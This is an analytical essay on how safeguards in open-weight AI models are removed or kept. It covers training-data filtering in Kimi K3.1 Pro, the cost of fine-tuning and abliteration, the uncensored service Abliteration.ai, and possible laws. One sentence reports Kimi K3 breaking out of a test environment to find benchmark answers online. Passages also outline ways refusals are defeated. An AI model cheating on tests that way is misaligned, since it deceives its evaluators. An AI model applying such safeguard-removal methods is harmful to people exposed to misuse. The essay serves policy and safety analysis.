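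Teaching is slower than uncovering, but 300 million tokens is not much for a computer. It is about one 1,800th of the text the models were originally trained on. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so the whole attack comes to

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations

A modern server processor that manages 400 trillion useful calculations a second would do this much computing in about nine hours, which costs around $22 at $2.50 an hour. The result therefore shows only that this much computing was not enough to undo the safeguard. It doesn't show that the computing needed for relearning is unaffordable.

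Getting the text is a bigger obstacle. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 300 million tokens is as long as 2,250 books of 100,000 words each, though an attacker could collect less and train on it more than once. The attacker would also have to know which material matters, find it, and spot errors in it. People who could do that well may not need much help from a model. But one capable group could do the work and publish the modified model, as the makers of uncensored models do, and everyone else could download it.

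### Information in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues report a clear weakness in their method. A filtered model lacks the dangerous knowledge but can still use it when someone supplies it in the prompt or connects the model to a search tool. OpenAI had likewise found in its tests of gpt-oss that a web browser accounted for part of the improvement in biology.

This weakness matters more when the information is easy to find. If it is on a public web page, a model with a browser can look it up, and the filter may make little difference. If it is scattered across specialist papers or known to only a few people, the user has to find it first, and a model that doesn't know the subject is less able to help with the search.

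The researchers tried to make it harder for the filtered models to use harmful information in the prompt by adding circuit breaking, which developers apply after pretraining. It trains the model so that harmful material scrambles its internal activations, while activations for ordinary text stay mostly the same. This helped, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. But none of the defenses they tested, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

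### Filtering in a commercial model

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to be the first large commercial open-weight model whose developer has published a measured effect of removing dangerous training data. The company launched it as a hosted service in late October 2026. According to Moonshot's explanation, summarized in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

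Moonshot then used its own test to compare the released model with a version trained without the removal. In each task, the model receives a program with a recently disclosed flaw, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. The version without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%.

The table adds other models' scores, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* and by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. It also includes ExploitBench, the public test that the British and American institutes used on Kimi K3. K3's ExploitBench score comes from the institutes, and the other figures come from Moonshot's announcement.

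| Model | Moonshot's internal test | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open) | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 57.1% | 54.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released (open) | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open) | 85.7% | not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal (unpublished) | 90.5% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | not given | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | not given | 91.0% |
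| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | not given | 100% |

Moonshot had promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 4. It published them on Hugging Face that day under a licence that allows people to modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

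### How much did the removal achieve?

The removal made the model fail about twice as often, on 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%. The version without the removal gained 57 points over K3 and the released version gained 48, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. Maier calls the effect "measurable but limited" and points out that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download.

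The effect may be too small to call "measurable." All five scores on the internal test match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 12, 17, 18 and 19). If the test has 21 tasks, the removal lowered the model's score by two tasks, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. If it has 42, the same percentages would mean a difference of four. Moonshot may have run the comparison several times, which would make it more reliable, but the scores alone don't establish that the removal worked.

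An attacker could also make up the difference by trying each task more times than the test allows. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, a score of 81% in three attempts would mean a success rate of about 42% per attempt. At that rate, at least one of five attempts would succeed 94% of the time, which is better than the other version did in three. This estimate is optimistic for the attacker, because real tasks vary in difficulty and the model may fail the hardest ones however often it tries.

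Nobody outside Moonshot can check the comparison, because the company hasn't published the version that scored 90.5% and the test is internal. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that no one has independently verified the results. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August for breaking out of a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Outsiders therefore have reason to ask how closely the company watched for cheating in its own tests. Because the weights are public, other researchers can measure what the released model can do, but not what it would have done without the removal.

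Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it doesn't claim to have made the model harmless. It says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams maintaining old software that nobody else reviews. This position is coherent, because making a capability free adds less danger when attackers can already buy it elsewhere.

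But the margin looks small. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench in July, and K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%. The comparison is rough because the institutes and Moonshot may have run the test differently. If it holds, an open model roughly matched July's best closed models in just over three months, even though its developer had tried to limit it. An open model can also pose more risk than an equally skilled closed one, because a closed model's provider can watch for attacks and close accounts.

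Moonshot may have had other reasons for the removal. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. The company could have wanted to avoid these export controls.

### Could someone put the skill back?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores what Moonshot removed. There are reasons to think restoring it would be easier than in the Deep Ignorance experiments. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all the training text from the beginning, while Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3 and reports removing material from later stages of training. Whatever K3 had already learned about security was presumably still in the weights. The released model also kept its general coding skill, which is most of what a person needs to learn hacking.

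OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests the opposite, because training that model on hacking challenges hardly improved it. However, OpenAI hadn't removed security material from gpt-oss beforehand, so the training had no known gap to fill. Moonshot's own comparison suggests that the right material can raise scores by up to 9.5 points.

The model's size adds to the cost. K3.1 Pro is as large as Kimi K3, so renting enough processors to hold it at 16 bits per weight would also cost about $4,200 a day, and fine-tuning needs more memory than running the model does. A hobbyist would have little reason to pay that for a few extra points. According to Moonshot's figures, someone who wanted a stronger open model for this purpose could have downloaded DeepSeek's instead.

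### What an adversary must spend

The approaches differ in how much they cost an attacker and in how well anyone has tested them.

| Safeguard | What an attacker needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | Less than $2.50 of computing for a 70-billion-weight model | Many teams have removed them |
| TAR | More than a few hundred training steps, in the original tests | Later teams found it weaker |
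| Filtering from the start | A large body of specialist text and the skill to choose it, or the information itself in the prompt | One team's experiments on small models |
| Removing data in later training (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Perhaps a few more attempts, or a different open model | The developer's own test, with no attempt at recovery |

Whether an attacker needs computing power or specialist knowledge may matter more than how much the attack costs. Computing power keeps getting cheaper. Specialist knowledge is harder to buy, and the person a developer most wants to stop often lacks it. This is the best argument for filtering, at least where a model can't easily look up the missing information.

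Filtering is also harder for the developer, who must decide what data to leave out before spending millions on training, whereas TAR can protect a finished model, though imperfectly. If a new danger is discovered a year after release, the only thorough remedy is to train a new model, and the old one will stay in circulation.

The share of questions a model answers correctly is a × q, where a is the share it attempts and q is the share of those it gets right. Refusal training lowers a, and filtering the training data lowers q. A compliance rate measures only a, so it can't measure the benefit of filtering.

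### Knowledge, skill and willingness

Filtering works best on narrow knowledge, because few documents contain it. Suppose a fact appears in 40 training documents and the filter removes 95% of them. The two that remain may be too few for the model to learn from. If a skill draws on 10 million documents, removing 95% still leaves 500,000, which is plenty.

Hacking is much more like the second case. To exploit a flaw in a program, someone has to read the code, work out what it does, notice where it goes wrong, and test ideas, just as programmers do when they fix bugs. Moonshot could remove documents and tasks labeled as security work, but the model would still learn most of the same steps from the ordinary coding work that remained. To remove the skill thoroughly, Moonshot would have had to remove much of what customers want from a coding model. This would explain why the released model still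 improved so much over K3.

Biology also takes more than facts. Troubleshooting an experiment requires judgment, and a capable model may infer some of what the filter removed. The multiple-choice questions in the Deep Ignorance experiments mostly test knowledge, so they provide less evidence about whether filtering limits practical help.

A model's willingness to write harmful text is even harder to filter out. A model doesn't need rare knowledge to write a racist joke, a threatening letter or a convincing scam email. It has learned about anger, prejudice and deceit from novels, news reports and history books, and a developer can't remove all of these without ruining the model. Training it to follow instructions then makes it inclined to write what people ask for. Even if a developer removed every scam email from the training data, a user could paste one into the prompt and ask for another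 like it.

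## Abliteration.ai: who answers for a modified model

On August 31, 2026, Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, California, began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 modified to remove its refusals. The Chinese company Z.ai had announced the original open-weight model 17 days earlier. People who want to use a very large model without refusals no longer have to edit it or own the hardware to run it. If a customer uses the service to do harm, responsibility could lie with several parties, including Z.ai, Abliteration.ai, and whoever supplies the servers. Different rules apply to each, and some have almost no duties.

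### What the company sells

Customers can use the model in a browser or connect their own software to it through an API. The company's homepage, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, says that software written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models needs only a new address and key to work with this one. It lists the intended customers as security testers, content moderation teams, machine learning researchers, and defense and government contractors. The company also generates training data that other models refuse to write, which a moderation team might need to train a filter to recognize abuse.

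*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company removed the refusals by abliteration. The company claims that the edit leaves the model's reasoning and coding skills unchanged. That may be nearly true, since most of the edits Young tested had little effect on ordinary skills, but one lowered a model's mathematics score by almost 19 points. The company doesn't offer the modified weights for download, according to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (Fame Systems, 2026), so outsiders can't easily check its claim.

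The homepage describes the service as "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." Customers can write their own rules, and the software then allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates each request. In the company's demonstration, one project permits work for an authorized security test, while another refuses to help someone harass a coworker. This is close to Hartford's idea of alignment as a separate layer, and it has the same weakness, since customers who want to misuse the model won't write rules to prevent it. The company also sets two limits itself. A spokesperson told Wright that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

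### What outsiders found

The technology site TechCrunch tested the service and published its report on September 3. According to Wright's later article, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, the model agreed to write code for stealing passwords from Chrome and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen. SC Media's summary of the same report, *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, adds that the company doesn't do robust identity checks.

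These findings don't contradict the company's statements, because neither request falls under its two limits and the company openly advertises offensive hacking. But without identity checks, it can't know how many of its customers are the professionals it describes. The tests also don't show how dangerous the model is, because it isn't clear from either summary whether the code or the biological advice would have worked.

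A co-founder, identified only as Devon, told TechCrunch that he wants defenders to "move as fast as possible", which involves imitating attackers. Security firms were divided about the service, and some AI safety experts raised concerns about misuse. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called it a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a gray market of companies selling similar models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

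That October, researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites, and developers rushed to repair their sites before criminals could attack them. The same week, Abliteration.ai released a cheaper model based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and aimed it at "defenders", among others. Both sides could find support in these events, because website owners could have used the model to test their repairs and criminals could have used it to look for unrepaired sites.

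### Why hosting matters

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). By the formula used earlier, it needs about 1,500 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight and 377 GB at 4 bits. Running the 16-bit version takes at least 19 server processors with 80 GB each, which would cost $1,140 a day at $2.50 an hour per processor. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* says this need for computing power limits the danger from modified copies.

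Hosting largely removes that limit. A customer who sends ten requests a day uses the processors for a few minutes, and other customers pay for the rest of the time. If 1,000 people split the $1,140 equally, each would pay $1.14 a day.

But hosting also lets the provider refuse a request. Akerman notes that users of closed models such as Claude can't modify protections that run on the provider's servers. The same is true of Abliteration.ai's customers. Although the company sells an uncensored model, it can still set rules for every customer, as it does with its two limits.

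Monitoring is harder because the company does not keep requests or responses by default. This protects a law firm's secrets, but investigators may find no record after a crime. A filter could still check each request as it arrives, but it would be less likely to detect someone who splits a harmful project into twenty innocent-looking questions over a week.

How much this matters depends on what the model can do. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, concluded that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks without human help. Tom's Hardware reports that in a test using flaws in Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Chance could easily explain that difference. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of attempts and Mythos in 6%, while Kimi K3 and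 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded. The cheaper service may therefore be much less dangerous than the original, though it uses a newer build of the DeepSeek model.

As released, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did. After Anthropic abliterated it, the refusal rate fell to 6%. According to Tom's Hardware, two simple techniques that don't change the weights also got past its safeguards, one in 64% of Anthropic's tests and the other in 92%. Anthropic sells competing closed models and has a commercial interest in warning about open ones. Still, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own assessment on September 17 and rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

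### The developer's licence

A developer's main legal control over a published model is its licence. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) covers anyone who uses or distributes the company's models, including people who run the weights on their own machines. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 explicitly forbids users from removing safety measures. The MIT licence, by contrast, lets people do almost anything with a model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Z.ai used it for earlier models such as GLM-4.5. If GLM-5.3 has the same licence, Z.ai has no contractual ground to object to Abliteration.ai's edit.

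A strict licence is only useful if the developer enforces it, and there are few public examples of enforcement. In one, according to the Heretic project, a legal notice on Meta's behalf led the project to remove its Llama derivatives. Whether copyright protects model weights is also legally unsettled. If it doesn't, a developer may have little claim against someone who got a copy from a third party and never accepted the terms.

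A company that sells access under its own name is easier to sue than an anonymous uploader. A developer could therefore use its licence to require commercial hosts to run a filter, even if it couldn't enforce the same rule on people running the model at home. But a developer competing for users may prefer the most permissive licence it can offer.

### The European threshold for modifiers

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the modification.

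Abliteration falls far below this threshold. Running a token through a model takes about two calculations per weight, and training on a token takes about six. Suppose someone runs 500,000 tokens through a model to prepare the edit, and the developer trained that model on 15 trillion tokens. The edit's share of the original computing is

(2 × 500,000) / (6 × 15 trillion) ≈ 1 / 90 million

The threshold is 30 million times higher. An automated tool that repeated the work 1,000 times in search of a better edit would still use only one 30,000th of the computing needed to reach it.

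Fine-tuning uses more computing, but still far too little to reach the one-third threshold. Gade and colleagues put the cost of training the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat at $553,000, a third of which is about $184,000, and they removed its refusals for less than $200. Even O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to reteach filtered models dangerous biology used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, or roughly 1/600 of what the threshold would require.

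A threshold based on computing is fairly easy to apply, and it spares a hospital that fine-tunes a model to write discharge letters from the duties of a major AI company. It could also cover someone who spends millions of dollars adding new abilities. A third of the computing used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $1.75 million, which is within the budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined for their attacker. But the threshold doesn't measure how a modification affects a model's safeguards.

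Lawmakers could instead impose duties on anyone who deliberately removes refusals from a sufficiently capable model. Such a rule would cover Abliteration.ai, but regulators would have to decide which models are capable enough and prove intent. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data may also weaken its refusals, and the rule would not cover a company that did this unknowingly. That company's customers might be exposed to some of the same harmful answers, but it would be unfair to treat it like a company that advertises a model without refusals.

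### Sites that distribute the files

Hugging Face's rules let it delete models and suspend accounts, but it openly lists thousands of abliterated models, so it evidently doesn't consider removing refusals a violation in itself.

A repository could set stricter rules for the most capable models, such as requiring a verified account from anyone who uploads a modified copy of a model that can carry out cyberattacks. This would affect few hobbyists, since most work on much smaller models. It would not affect Abliteration.ai, which needs a repository only to download the original GLM-5.3 and does not upload its modified version.

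### Companies that run the model

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of models in the Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Sentinel*, calls for obligations that "follow the supply chain to inference providers", the companies that run models for others. It proposes that developers test how well a model resists abliteration before publishing it. Inference providers could run classifiers on requests and responses and check who their customers are. The same duties would apply to Venice.ai.

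Identity checks would deter some people from asking for help with a crime, since the provider would know their names. They would also let a provider give real professionals access that it denies to others. Anthropic did something similar when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That program shows that vetted access can be useful for defense, but a company can check a few chosen partners far more carefully than thousands of customers who sign up online.

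Criminals can also use stolen identities or a front company, and a provider can move to a country without such rules. McGuire complained that American technology was helping to develop and operate these models, which suggests that duties could extend to the cloud companies that rent out processors. However, a cloud company may not know what its customers are running, and finding out could mean inspecting private data from thousands of unrelated businesses.

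### What the US government has done

WXXI News describes growing attention from lawmakers. In late April 2026, the research consortium NCITE demonstrated modified models to members of the House of Representatives. In August, the Trump administration introduced a framework under which the largest American developers voluntarily submit new models for a government safety check before release. Wright reports that open-source models are exempt and that no other federal policy requires developers to include particular safeguards.

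Several proposals in Congress would go further, but most focus on original developers. A House draft from June would require safety plans and twice-yearly outside audits, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. These requirements would apply only to companies that train the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They would almost certainly not apply to a startup that modifies someone else's model.

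The same draft would bar states for three years from regulating how AI systems are built, while letting them regulate how the systems are used. It isn't obvious which category abliteration would fall under. Modifying the model looks like building, but selling access to the result looks more like use, so a state might still be able to require identity checks from a hosting company.

Other proposals would give the government power over individual models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft in September that would also create a duty of care for AI companies. Such powers could stop an American company from hosting GLM-5.3, but they couldn't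 erase copies that people already have or stop a Chinese developer from publishing new models from abroad.

Lawsuits are another possible way to hold companies responsible. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. For modified models, much would depend on who counts as the developer. If only the company that trained the original model counts, Z.ai could face a claim over a model whose refusals someone else removed, while Abliteration.ai might avoid one.

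Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote that it was still unclear by December 1 what the party would do about AI. They thought states might act sooner.

### Costs of new duties

Much of the research on how refusals work depends on modified models. Arditi and colleagues had to suppress a single direction to show that it largely controls refusal, and researchers cannot test tamper resistance without tampering with models. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Sirisha Rambhatla, who worked on TamperBench, calls open-weight models essential to research and accountability, even though her team found serious weaknesses in them. A ban on removing refusals would make this work illegal unless it allowed exemptions, which universities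 would get more easily than independent researchers would.

Compliance would also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If it costs $200,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $2 million and 0.04% for one that earns $500 million. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that competition among hosting companies pushes prices toward the cost of computing. If new duties drove small hosts out of business, customers could pay more and have to rely on a few large companies.

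The institute wants more open releases. It proposes that leading American developers get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security and, in return, regularly publish capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations. This could reduce dependence on Chinese models, but evaluators would learn little about the risk after release unless they also tested copies with refusals removed.

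These objections are strongest against rules for everyone who modifies or shares a model. They are weaker against a duty on companies that sell access to a model as capable as GLM-5.3, because researchers could still modify models on their own machines and most hobbyist models would be too weak to be covered. Security testers would lose some privacy and convenience, but many already have to prove who they are and what they have permission to attack before a client lets them start.
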